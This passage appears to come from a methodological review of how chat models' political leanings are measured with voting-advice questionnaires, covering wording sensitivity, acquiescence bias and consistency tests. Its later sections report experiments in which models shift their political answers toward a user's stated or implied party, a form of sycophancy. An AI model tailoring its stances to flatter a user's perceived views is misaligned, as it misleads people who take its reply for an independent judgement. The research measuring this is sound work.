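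GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when the prompt asked how it perceived the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when the prompt told it to state its opinion. These two positions are 3 points apart, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's 2020 chart. The Mistral model scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social axis when asked for its "perspective", and −6.0 and −3.5 when asked how it "perceives" the statements. Researchers can't correct for the word "perceive" by shifting every model's score in the same direction, because it went with a less left-wing economic score for GPT-3.5 and a more left-wing one for Mistral.

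GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, agreeing under at least one version of the question and disagreeing under another. Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten versions. The experiment therefore measured the models' quadrant reliably, but not GPT-3.5's position on sexual morality. Because the temperature was zero, the contradictions include statements on which a model was almost evenly divided, as well as any on which it switched from one firm answer to another.

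### Keeping only the answers that pass every test

Röttger and colleagues varied the introductory question but not the statements. Ceron and colleagues varied both, using 239 voting-advice statements from Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland.

The researchers first made five variants of each statement. GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases. Native speakers wrote a negation by adding "not" or its equivalent, and a semantic opposite by changing the main verb or an adjective, or as little else as possible. With machine translation into English, this produced 1,434 sentences. The researchers then wrote six instructions. In three they asked for the model's own judgement, and in the other three they told it to classify the statement, for instance as "beneficial" or "harmful" to society in the long run. They also made a version of each instruction with the two labels swapped.

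The researchers set aside the unclear replies among the 30 to each prompt and calculated the share of the rest that were in favour. They counted the answer as settled only if the 95% interval around that share was entirely above 55% or entirely below 45%. With 30 clear replies, this takes at least 22 on the same side. A statement passed the whole battery if the model gave a settled answer, kept it for the paraphrases and the swapped labels, and reversed it for the negation and the opposite. The researchers used only the statements that passed to assess the model's politics.

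Llama 2 70B gave a settled answer to more than 80% of the statements, but Mistral 7B and Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, did so for only about 40%. The next table gives results for the other kinds of variation. The first column of figures is the share of all 239 statements on which the model took the same side under all six instructions. The other columns give Cohen's kappa between answers to the original statements and answers to their variants, for a sample of 50 statements. A consistent respondent would score close to 1 on paraphrases and close to −1 on negations and opposites.

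| Respondent | Same side under all six instructions | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 35.9% | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.3% | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 66.9% | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.8% | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.8% | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.8% | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Six students | not tested | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

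Llama 2 70B handled paraphrases as well as the students did, but every model did much worse than they did on reversed statements, where the two smallest models did no better than chance. The students were not perfectly consistent either. Only one of the six reported English as a mother tongue, so native speakers might have been more consistent.

Ceron and colleagues conclude that only models with at least 20 billion parameters, among which they count GPT-3.5, can reliably be said to lean left. The smaller models also matched left-wing parties best, but they gave so few dependable answers that they took no clear position on most issues.

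On the statements that survived, the answers of the medium-sized and large models favoured an expanded welfare state, a liberal society and environmental protection, though the two larger Llama models favoured environmental protection only moderately. These positions fit a left-wing party, but Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 also tended to support law-and-order policies. The models' answers also moderately favoured a liberal economy and restrained public spending, and showed no clear position on migration. The law-and-order result is the most surprising. It is also the least certain, because the annotators agreed least on which statements belonged under that heading.

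Three paraphrases cover only a few of the ways to word a statement. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), which uses Swiss candidates' answers, automatically creates 50 paraphrases per question. Automatic rewording saves work, but a person still has to check that the meaning has stayed the same. Ceron and colleagues had native speakers read 60 of their paraphrases to check this.

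### How a habit of agreeing can look like ideology

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, would explain why models do so badly on negations. If a model answers "agree" to both "Air traffic is to be taxed more heavily" and its negation, the answers don't show a position on the tax. Whether acquiescence also distorts the political score depends on how the questionnaire is worded.

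Suppose that a model agrees automatically with a share *a* of the statements. On the rest, it responds to the content and takes the left-wing side with probability *q*. If agreeing is the left-wing answer to a share *w* of the statements, the model's expected share of left-wing answers is

(1 − *a*)*q* + *aw*.

The table applies this to two questionnaires with 40 statements each. In the first, agreeing is the left-wing answer to 30 statements and the right-wing answer to 10. The second has 20 of each.

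| Model | Left-wing answers, 30–10 | Left-wing answers, 20–20 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference, no automatic agreement | 50% | 50% |
| No preference, agrees automatically 30% of the time | 57.5% | 50% |
| Agrees with everything | 75% | 50% |
| Prefers the right-wing side 60% of the time, agrees automatically 30% of the time | 50.5% | 43% |

On the uneven questionnaire, a model with no preference appears to lean left, and a model with a moderate right-wing preference appears neutral. Balancing the questionnaire removes both errors of direction, but the result still understates the strength of the preference. The model in the last row gives left-wing answers 43% of the time, rather than the 40% its preference alone would produce, because the automatic answers pull the result towards the middle.

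A researcher can balance any questionnaire by adding a reversed version of every statement, and can also use the pairs to measure the habit of agreeing automatically. A respondent without the habit agrees with exactly one statement in each pair, so the agreement rates for the originals and the reversals add up to 100%. With automatic agreement, the total is 100% plus *a*. If a model agrees with 58% of the originals and 72% of the reversals, the total is 130%, so it agrees automatically 30% of the time. The researcher can then calculate *q* from *a*. This method assumes that each reversal is exact, and negations come closer to this than semantic opposites do.

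Real questionnaires can be quite uneven in how many statements move the score each way when the respondent agrees. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed the Political Compass Test's hidden scoring and found that 18 statements count towards the economic axis, with agreement moving the respondent left on half of them and right on the other half. On the social axis, agreement moves the score one way for 31 statements and the other way for 12. Under the test's weights, a model that always chose the first option listed, whatever the statement, would land in the middle of the economic axis but 4.36 points off centre on the social one.

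According to Röttger and colleagues, a 2023 study by Hartmann and colleagues found that ChatGPT looked considerably more centrist when the statements in the Political Compass Test were negated. We would expect this if part of its original score came from a response habit, but also if the model handled negation badly.

Acquiescence would push a model's party scores to the left in voting advice applications. Ceron and colleagues simulated a respondent who agrees with everything and found that it matched parties of the left and centre better than parties of the right, which answered "disagree" more often. To check whether this was the whole explanation, they looked separately at the statements that a model had reliably rejected, where automatic agreement cannot produce a match. Left-wing parties were still the closest. For Llama 2 70B, agreement on these statements was 10% with the left, 5.1%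 with the centre and 2.5% with the right. The percentages are low because the model rejected few statements.

Their battery, however, is harder to pass for a model that opposes a policy than for one that supports it. A model that supports the policy has to answer "no" only to the negation and the opposite, while one that opposes it has to answer "no" to the original, three paraphrases and the version with swapped labels. If a yes-bias independently turned one "no" in five into a "yes", 64% of the supported policies would pass but only 33% of the opposed ones. This may partly explain why most of the surviving answers were "agree". Using as many reversed as unreversed versions would remove the difference.

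### Whether models lean towards "yes" or "no"

Survey researchers put the effect of acquiescence on people's answers at about 10%. It is less clear that chat models show the same effect. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) compared nine models' answers to 2,578 pairs of survey questions, with the two versions differing in a way known to bias people. The models generally did not reproduce the human patterns, according to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026). Models trained on human feedback reacted less to the changes that bias people and more to those that do not.

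Only 176 of Tjuatja and colleagues' questions concerned acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objects to their wording. Tjuatja and colleagues had reworded neutral questions to begin with phrases such as "wouldn't you say", and both "yes" and "no" can be ambiguous answers to such questions. Braun ran a larger test with five models and tens of thousands of question variations in English, German and Polish. The questions were about legal texts, for instance whether a contract clause was valid or void. In the neutral version, the model chose between "valid" and "void". Other versions read "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

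In English, changing the neutral question to a plain yes/no question raised the number of answers rejecting the claim in all five models, by between 31% and 203%. GPT-4o rejected it in 37% of cases when choosing between two words and in 63% when answering yes or no. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

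Braun's counts support only part of this conclusion. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so the two shares of "yes" should add up to 100%. They add up to 98% for GPT-4o, but to between 120% and 130% for the other four models, which said "yes" too often to be consistent. Braun finds extra "no" answers to the "disagree" question by comparing them with rejections in the neutral version, but "no" to that question means accepting the claim. Comparing rejections with rejections shows that all five models rejected the claim more often under both questions than in the neutral version. The models seem to have had a tendency to reject the claim more than a preference for a particular word. If this also happened with political statements, it would raise a model's agreement with parties that often answer "disagree", which in Ceron and colleagues'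 data are parties of the right.

Hasan and colleagues provide evidence on models from 2026. They gave 29 models 14,320 simple logic problems about what is probable, some with the correct answer "yes" and the others "no". They measured each model's lean by subtracting its accuracy on the "no" problems from its accuracy on the "yes" problems. The smallest Qwen 3 model leaned 84 points towards "yes", and a small Gemma 4 model leaned 66 points towards "no". The larger models leaned less, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 10 points towards "yes", Claude Opus 4.7 at 25 towards "no" and GPT-5.4 mini at 34 towards "no". Because models lean in different directions, we can't apply the same correction to every score.

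The form of the negation also mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78% of the problems correctly when the question began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but 21% when it began "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". Its share of "yes" answers rose from 10% to 66%. In everyday English, "Is it not correct that...?" often invites agreement, so a model that fails a negation test may have read the question differently than the researcher intended.

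A statement about air travel taxes has no correct answer, unlike a logic problem or a question about a contract clause. A model without a settled view on the tax may rely more on its response habits than it would when solving a problem. It may also behave differently when it can reason at length, which Hasan and colleagues prevented where they could. Their results and Braun's are reasons to measure these habits on the political statements themselves.

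### How a ranking can be stable when single answers are not

Sakhawat and colleagues offer the strongest reply to these doubts. Besides the repeated runs, they put three political quizzes to seven models, among them Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2, using ten introductory questions from Röttger and colleagues' experiment. They then divided the variation in the scores into a part due to the model, a part due to the introductory question and a remainder, measuring each factor's share of the total with eta squared (η²).

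On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, the model accounted for 97% of the variation and the introductory question for 0.5%. The paper's summary gives the model's share as over 90%, which is true for eight of the nine axes in the three quizzes, but it was 73% on the authority axis of a quiz called SapplyValues. The introductory question never accounted for more than 2%. The main text and the appendix give somewhat different figures for the same axes, but the conclusion is the same with either set.

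Differences between models still account for about 97% of the variation in economic scores when we leave out Grok 4.1 Fast and recalculate from the published averages and standard deviations. Including Grok could have inflated this share, which grows when the models are far apart. Grok scored 3.0 on the economic axis, while the other six models scored between −2.5 and −6.3, and it accounts for nearly three-quarters of the variation between the models' averages.

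These models were also much steadier than GPT-3.5 had been. Their scores on each axis of the Political Compass Test had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points across the ten introductory questions. Part of the improvement may come from the fixed system prompt, which described the task as a standardised survey, listed the answer codes and required a single code in reply. The introductory question, which varied, was therefore only one line among many.

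η² can be high even when many answers are unstable. Suppose that two models each answer 60 statements, and that on 20 of them the wording of the prompt decides the answer as if by a coin toss. On the other 40, model A always gives the left-wing answer, while model B gives 20 left-wing answers and 20 right-wing ones. Model A will average 50 left-wing answers and model B 30. Each total will typically vary by only about 2 from one wording to the next, because changes in one direction mostly cancel changes in the other, so model A will almost always score further left. The variance between the models is 100 and the variance from wording is 5. The model therefore accounts for 95% of the total variance, even though a third of the individual answers are no evidence of a position.

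The small share for the introductory question may understate the effect of wording, because it includes only effects that a wording has on all the models together. If "perceive" moves one model to the left and another to the right, as it did in 2024, the effect goes into the remainder, which was about a quarter of the variation on the SapplyValues authority axis. Each model answered only once per wording, so the analysis cannot separate the effects of wording in this remainder from random sampling.

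Sakhawat and colleagues also left the statements and the order of the options unchanged, so their 2% covers only one of the seven kinds of variation, and one of the mildest. They argue that a standardised test loses its meaning when researchers rewrite its items, which is a fair reason not to compare scores from a rewritten quiz with scores from the original. A response habit would not reduce the model's share. A model that always agreed would have the same score under all ten introductory questions, and the analysis would attribute its distance from the other models to the model itself.

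The result can reverse when the researcher varies something else. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, kept the wording fixed and had seven models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4.3, answer with no assigned role and in 12 political roles, from moderate to extreme. The role accounted for 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on the social one, while the model accounted for less than 3% on both. The two studies are compatible because η² depends on the mix of models and prompts in each experiment, so "over 90%" is not a general measure of how firm models' opinions are.

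Averaging over many wordings, as Faulborn and colleagues do with their 30 prompt versions, makes an overall score more dependable because random changes cancel out. Averaging doesn't remove response habits unless the wordings include reversals, and it cannot make a single answer dependable. People who ask a chat model about one policy receive a single answer, so the stability of each stance matters more to them than the stability of the average.

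Newer models still differ widely in how stable their stances on single issues are. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) put 24 contested issues to several models, first directly and then with four other prompting methods. Mistral's stance changed under at least one method on 19 of the 24 issues, while Grok 3 mini's changed least often. OpenAI's o3-mini was the only model to stay neutral on the Kashmir dispute when asked directly, but it was no longer neutral under any of the other four methods. On the blockade of Qatar, no model's stance changed under any method.

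No one seems to have published a test of the leading models of 2026 that combines paraphrases, negations, opposites and swapped options on voting-advice statements. Evidence from Sakhawat and colleagues suggests that these models would answer more consistently than those of 2024 when only the instruction changes. Their responses to reversed statements are harder to predict, because Claude Opus 4.7 responded so differently to two forms of the same negation.

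## How the model's picture of the person asking changes its answers

Suppose one user says they belong to the FDP, Germany's economically liberal party, and another says they are a trade unionist. Both then ask a chat model whether Germany should have a minimum wage of 15 euros. If the model opposes the wage for the first user and supports it for the second, it is being sycophantic, meaning that it fits its answers to the views it thinks the user holds. A party agreement score would then describe only the answers given to one kind of user.

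Sycophancy moves a model's answers toward the user's political views, so a researcher can test for it by presenting the same question as coming from people on opposite political sides. Ordinary sensitivity to wording has no set political direction. Rewording can move different models in opposite directions, as the word "perceive" did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

Sycophancy also differs from role-play on request, where the user asks the model to answer as someone else would. Kwakernaak (2026), in *Moral Priming*, had four models fill in the Dutch StemWijzer on behalf of invented voters. The prompts described each voter's moral values but did not name a party. The answers landed near several groups of parties. A model that gave every voter the same answers would have failed the task, so the spread is not evidence for or against sycophancy. In practice the two can be hard to separate.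 For example, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" may describe the person asking or instruct the model to answer as a conservative Republican would.

People give systematically different survey answers depending on who seems to be asking, which survey researchers call interviewer effects. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, compare chat models' answers to these effects, citing a 1988 study of how the interviewer's race affected Black Americans' answers to questions about race. Survey researchers can vary the interviewers and measure the difference, and Törnberg and Schimmel want tests of chat models to vary who appears to be asking in the same way. The comparison is limited because a person also holds opinions when no interviewer is present, so we can treat the interviewer's influence as an error in measuring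 a real view. A chat model answers only when prompted, and any prompt may contain hints about who wrote it.

### An experiment that changed only the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models in April 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation: 25 from its Political Typology quiz and more than 1,500 from its regular opinion surveys. For 1,540 of the survey questions, they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered.

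The researchers first asked every model every question with no information about the asker. They then asked the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, along with the two quizzes, under six conditions. One had no introduction. In the other five, a single sentence introduced the asker as a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican, a university researcher auditing AI, or a researcher at a progressive or a conservative think tank. The questions and answer options never changed. The two phases produced 30,990 responses.

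The researchers used the Wasserstein distance to decide which party an answer was closer to. It measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the response scale to match another. When a model gives a single answer, the distance is the average number of steps between that answer and the party supporters' answers, divided by the largest possible number of steps. For example, if a question has four ordered options and 60% of Democrats choose the first, 30% the second and 10% the third, a model that chooses the first is 0.5 steps away on average. The largest possible number of steps is 3, so the model's distance from the Democrats is 0.17. If most Republicans choose the third or fourth option, its distance from them will be much larger.

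When given no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Their answers were closer to Democrats' on 57% to 63% of the 1,540 survey questions. The next table gives the results for the 500 most divisive questions. Its last column comes from a 30-question follow-up in which the models had to name the option that "the person asking this question wants to hear" before giving their own answer.

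| What the prompt said about the asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats | Replies naming the Democrats' option as the one the asker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% | 75% |
| University researcher auditing AI | within 5 points of the above | not stated |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The Republican introduction lowered the share of questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass Test, scored here from −2 (left) to 2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to 0.47. Five of the six models crossed the midpoint, and the sixth, GPT-4o, moved to −0.50. These shifts were much larger than random variation between repeated runs.

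### Why the movement to the right looks eight times larger

The models moved 8.0 times as far towards Republicans under the Republican introduction as towards Democrats under the Democratic one, by the paper's main measure. All six models showed this asymmetry. The probability of such agreement by chance is 0.031, the lowest value the test can give with six models.

The direction is therefore well supported, but the ratio of 8.0 is sensitive to small changes because its divisor is close to zero. The average movement was 0.081 to the right and 0.010 to the left. When the researchers measured both movements as changes in the distance from Democrats, the ratio was about 13. When they averaged four runs, the leftward movement was zero, so the ratio was undefined.

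The leftward movement is small partly because the models had little room to move left. In the example with four options, a model that already chooses the first option cannot get any closer to the Democrats, who are divided. The percentages in the table also cannot exceed 100%. If we take the middle of each range, the Democratic introduction raised the share from about 74% to 89%, which is 58% of the possible increase. The Republican introduction lowered it from 74% to about 29%, which is 61% of the possible decrease. Measured this way, the two introductions had nearly the same effect.

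Törnberg and Schimmel accept that a ceiling fits their data. They also see evidence that the models accommodate the user, because those furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for the Republican (a correlation of 0.80). They argue that a model with firm left-wing convictions should have moved less. But with six models, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0 to 0.98. The correlation would also arise if the models had treated the introduction as an instruction to answer like a Republican, because they would all have ended up in roughly the same place and those that started further left would have moved further.

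The think-tank introductions are better evidence against the role-play explanation. A user who says "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes" mentions a conservative institution but is hardly asking the model to answer like a conservative. The models' answers still shifted to the right, though less than with the explicit party label. Some of the shift under the party label is therefore probably sycophancy, and some may be role-play.

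### Whether an imagined researcher explains the default lean

The paper also argues, as its title states, that the usual left lean is partly sycophancy. According to this argument, models take a bare multiple-choice question to come from a researcher, associate researchers with left-wing views, and answer accordingly. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst in 94% of 353 descriptions, and cited the multiple-choice format as the clue in 91%. They also named the Democrats' option as the answer the asker wanted 75% of the time, almost as often as when the asker was a declared progressive.

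These replies are weak evidence about what caused the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that a model's description of its reasoning can differ from the computation behind its output. A model that would choose the Democrats' option anyway might also name it as the one the asker wants, so its lean would explain what it says the asker wants, rather than the reverse. The descriptions also don't fit together well, since the models put the default asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

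Introducing the asker as an academic auditor barely changed the models' answers, so an introduction alone does not move them to the right. We would expect this result if the models were already answering as if to an academic, but also if they had a political lean of their own, since the introduction contains no political information.

A small additional experiment provided a more informative test by replacing the researcher with "an ordinary American answering a survey", a student doing homework for a civics class, or a retiree filling in a mailed survey. On the same 30 questions, the average distance from Democrats rose by only 0.03 for the retiree and 0.04 for the ordinary American, and didn't rise for the student, compared with a rise of 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the default lean were mostly an accommodation to a left-wing academic, it should have shrunk considerably for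 the retiree.

So most of the default lean remains when the asker is an ordinary citizen. Also, by the researchers' coding, agreement is right-wing on 36 of the Political Compass Test's statements and left-wing on 20, so a habit of agreeing would have moved scores to the right and hidden some of the lean. The experiment supports the conclusion that a score obtained without information about the asker does not predict what the models will tell a self-declared Republican. It doesn't establish that the score would be much closer to the centre if the models did not assume the asker was a researcher.

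### "I am Friedrich Merz" and "You are Friedrich Merz"

Batzner and colleagues put the 418 voting-advice statements in *GermanPartiesQA*, taken from the Wahl-O-Mat, to commercial models again after adding a description of one of six parliamentary group leaders from several parties. The description gave the politician's name, party, gender, year of birth and education. In one version it began "I am", which presented the politician as the user. In the other it began "You are", which told the model to play the politician. They expected the model to adapt partially in the first version, as a sycophant would, and completely in the second.

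The table gives GPT-3.5's agreement with the politician's own party, calculated by the Wahl-O-Mat formula.

| Politician's party | No politician named | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8% | 69.2% | 65.4% |
| Greens | 63.5% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| SPD | 61.6% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| FDP | 53.3% | 62.0% | 61.0% |
| CDU/CSU | 54.7% | 63.4% | 67.8% |
| AfD | 43.3% | 54.6% | 55.9% |

The two versions had similar effects, and neither made the answers adapt completely. Even when GPT-3.5 was told to be the AfD's Alice Weidel, its answers agreed more with the CDU/CSU and the FDP (64% each) than with the AfD.

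These results also show how much the asymmetry between left and right depends on the measure. With no politician named, GPT-3.5's agreement with the Greens was 20 points higher than its agreement with the AfD. This gap grew by 18 points when the user claimed to be the Greens' leader and fell by 29 points when the user claimed to be the AfD's leader. The shift to the right was 1.6 times as large as the shift to the left. GPT-3.5 started much further from the limits of the scale than the models in the American experiment, which would help explain why its two shifts were closer in size than theirs.

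The size of the change also differed between models. In the 2025 version of their paper, which covers three of the other models in this experiment, Batzner and colleagues report that a description of a CDU/CSU politician raised agreement with that party by more than 24 points for GPT-4o, 12 for Cohere's Command R+ and 2 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude's small change does not prove that its views were firm, since it answered "neutral" to most statements.

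Because "I am" and "You are" gave such similar results, Batzner and colleagues propose the term "persona-based steerability" instead of sycophancy. They define it as a systematic shift from the model's default answers towards the documented positions of the person described in the prompt. "Sycophancy" suggests flattery, and a questionnaire cannot show a model's intentions or how a user perceives its answers. The new term fits what they measured, but two prompts can produce shifts of similar size for different reasons, and the distinction between them still matters to users. Someone who asks for an imitation of Friedrich Merz knows that the answer is an imitation, while someone who only mentions their party may take the reply for an independent judgement.

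Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked models to comment on short news items about 450 American policy questions. Three judging models, two of which were also among the models tested, scored the comments from −10 (left) to 10 (right). In five of the models, the researchers varied both the user's political identity and the role they assigned to the model. The role explained 11% to 25% of the variation in the comments' scores, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far information about the user shifted those scores. A model playing a conservative started further to the right, but the user's identity still shifted its comments by about the same amount. This suggests that role-play and accommodation to the user are at least partly separate.

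The same study tested how 13 models respond to a label for the user, such as "Committed Conservatives", and to an opinion the user expresses. All 13 moved towards the label's side, but the models that reacted most to labels tended to react least to opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, wrote comments that were 15.8 points apart for right-wing and left-wing labels, yet it moved away from opinions that came without a label. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed its sycophancy. The scores for individual models are approximate, because the judging models' ratings correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings of 100 comments.

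### Cues in the wording of a question

People often reveal their politics without naming a party. Someone who writes "illegal immigrants" is more likely to favour strict immigration rules than someone who writes "undocumented migrants". In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) use the term "ideological mimicry" for a shift in a model's stance towards the position such signals convey. They tested ten models on ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, with both multiple-choice and free-text answers, and scored the stances on a five-point scale.

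One treatment swapped only the politically loaded terms in each question. The models' stances on the two versions differed by 0.74 points on average. Seven models with downloadable weights switched sides in 16.9% of the pairs, compared with 4.2% for three closed models. Most of the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

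In another treatment, the question contained an assumption, for instance that immigration puts pressure on public services or that it contributes to economic growth. Opposing assumptions moved the stances 1.14 points apart. This effect is harder to interpret as sycophancy, because an assumption about public services is also a reason for a policy, and the model may be responding to that reason rather than to the person. Loaded terms have a similar but weaker ambiguity, because "illegal" both describes the migrants and hints at the speaker's politics.

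In a third treatment, the researchers avoided this ambiguity by leaving the question unchanged and adding a short biography of the user. Stances differed between liberal and conservative biographies by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open models, and by 0.61 and 0.68 points in the two closed models with enough usable answers. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. The models seem to have reacted mainly to the user's stated politics, and much less to characteristics that might hint at them.

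Timoneda came closer to ordinary use by having scripted users reveal their views over several turns before asking about abortion. On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores favour legal abortion, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Its default was 6.79, so it moved nearly as far in one direction as in the other. The user's politics mainly affected whether Claude Opus 4.8 took a position at all. It did so in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and 3% of its replies to everyone else. A party score that leaves out refusals would not show this difference.

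On climate change and Nazism, where Timoneda had defined a correct answer in advance, five of the six systems gave that answer whatever the user had said. Most statements in voting-advice questionnaires, however, concern contested issues like abortion.

### What happens in people's own accounts

All these studies used invented askers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an experiment with real ones. A Princeton research group ran it in the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, with 160 ChatGPT users recruited in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions about candidates, the administration, local election news and whom to vote for through each participant's own account. It sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

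The researchers repeated each question because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same. Two judging models, which were not shown the memory setting, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side). The researchers took the average difference between answers with and without memory and subtracted the average difference between answers given under the same setting. If the first were 0.6 points and the second 0.5, for example, memory would account for 0.1 points.

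The actual effect was about that size, at 0.12 standard deviations or roughly 0.1 points. On average, memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. The analysis is preliminary.

A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is less than 2% of the length of the seven-point scale. Changing the asker to a conservative Republican moved GPT-5's score by 38% of the length of the Political Compass scale. The two measures can't be compared exactly, but several differences between the experiments help explain the gap.

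- **The cue is weaker.** The invented askers stated their party or ideology immediately before the question. A real user's history may consist of recipes and work emails, and the researchers never told ChatGPT what participants had said about their politics. If one user in ten had a revealing history and received answers shifted by a full standard deviation, while nobody else's changed, the average would also be 0.10.

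- **The questions ask for something else.** A question about where the Senate candidates in Ohio stand has a largely factual answer, and ChatGPT can discuss both sides. In the American questionnaire experiment, the model had to choose one letter on questions selected because they divided the parties. A slight change in its inclination could then move the recorded answer by a whole option or more.

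- **The comparison is narrower.** The Princeton researchers compared each user's answers with and without memory. If memory moved answers by 0.10 standard deviations for Democrats and by as much in the opposite direction for Republicans, the two groups' answers would be 0.20 apart. Even with memory off, the model can often see a user's name and approximate location, so the comparison may also miss some personalisation.

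- **The system is different.** Participants used the ChatGPT website, which adds its own instructions and tools. The questionnaire experiment sent prompts directly to older models without a system prompt.

No one has yet measured how much each of these contributes. A researcher could first put the same Wahl-O-Mat statements to the same accounts three times: with memory off, with the user's ordinary memory, and after the user has told ChatGPT which party they support. If the party score moved only in the last case, the main explanation would be that ordinary memory gives a weak cue. If the score hardly moved even then, the cause would have to be the product or the newer model, because the questions would be the same kind as in the earlier experiments.

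## Problems built into statements written for citizens

Even if a chat model gave every user the same firm answers, its party percentages would still depend on the statements. VAA builders write and select these statements to help citizens tell parties apart in one election. Researchers who use them to describe a model's politics inherit that selection, along with wording faults that survey methodologists have criticised for years.

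### How builders choose statements

Builders of voting aid applications typically start with a long list of statements, cut it to a shortlist and then pick the final 30 or so. Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, describe the usual criteria. Statements should concern important political topics, cover many different issues and distinguish the parties. Some builders also let the parties veto a statement or negotiate its wording. Builders don't systematically check how often a selection would lead the application to recommend each party.

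Questionnaire builders leave out statements that every party supports, because these cannot help anyone choose between parties. This makes the parties look further apart than they are. Suppose a model agrees with a left-wing party on 80% of the statements and with a right-wing party on 30%. Suppose also that the questionnaire represents only half of politics, and that on the other half the two parties agree with each other and the model agrees with both 95% of the time. Over the whole of politics, the model's agreement would be 87.5% with the left-wing party and 62.5% with the right-wing one, a gap of 25 points instead of 50.

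Van Camp, Lefevere and Walgrave (2014), in *The content and formulation of statements in Voting Advice Applications*, examined 954 statements from 26 such applications for national elections between 2002 and 2012, including editions of StemWijzer, Wahl-O-Mat and Smartvote. On 93% of the statements, at least one of the larger parties took the opposite side from the others. About a fifth of these statements isolated a single party. Anyone who sides with the majority on such a statement disagrees only with the isolated party. If a German questionnaire often isolates the AfD, the AfD will score badly with everyone who holds mainstream views, whether of the left or the right.

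The mix of topics also differs from that of an election campaign. When Van Camp and colleagues compared the statements with party manifestos on 13 topics, the economy took up 23% of the manifestos but only 4% of the statements, while government finances and taxes took up 5% of the manifestos and 14% of the statements. Across all 13 topics, the shares were essentially unrelated (a correlation of −0.18). Part of the gap on the economy arises because an economic policy often becomes a statement about taxes or spending. The economy, government finances, work and social security together make up 46% of the manifestos and 37% of the statements.

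The mix of economic and cultural statements also differs between sites. On StemWijzer, 31% of the statements concerned the economic division between left and right, and 35% concerned the cultural division between conservatives and progressives. On Wahl-O-Mat, the figures were 33% and 23%. A model with progressive cultural views and no economic leaning could therefore look further left on StemWijzer, the Dutch site, than on Wahl-O-Mat, the German one.

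Lefevere and Walgrave (2014), in *A perfect match?*, used the Belgian site Do the Vote Test to test how such differences affect the advice voters get. When the questionnaire contained more left-right statements, left-wing voters were more likely to get a left-wing party as their best match, and right-wing voters a right-wing one. Parties with more extreme positions also gained. If a model consistently gives left-wing answers, its best match would presumably move from a moderate left-wing party towards a more radical one as the number of left-right statements rose.

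### Half a million questionnaires from 50 statements

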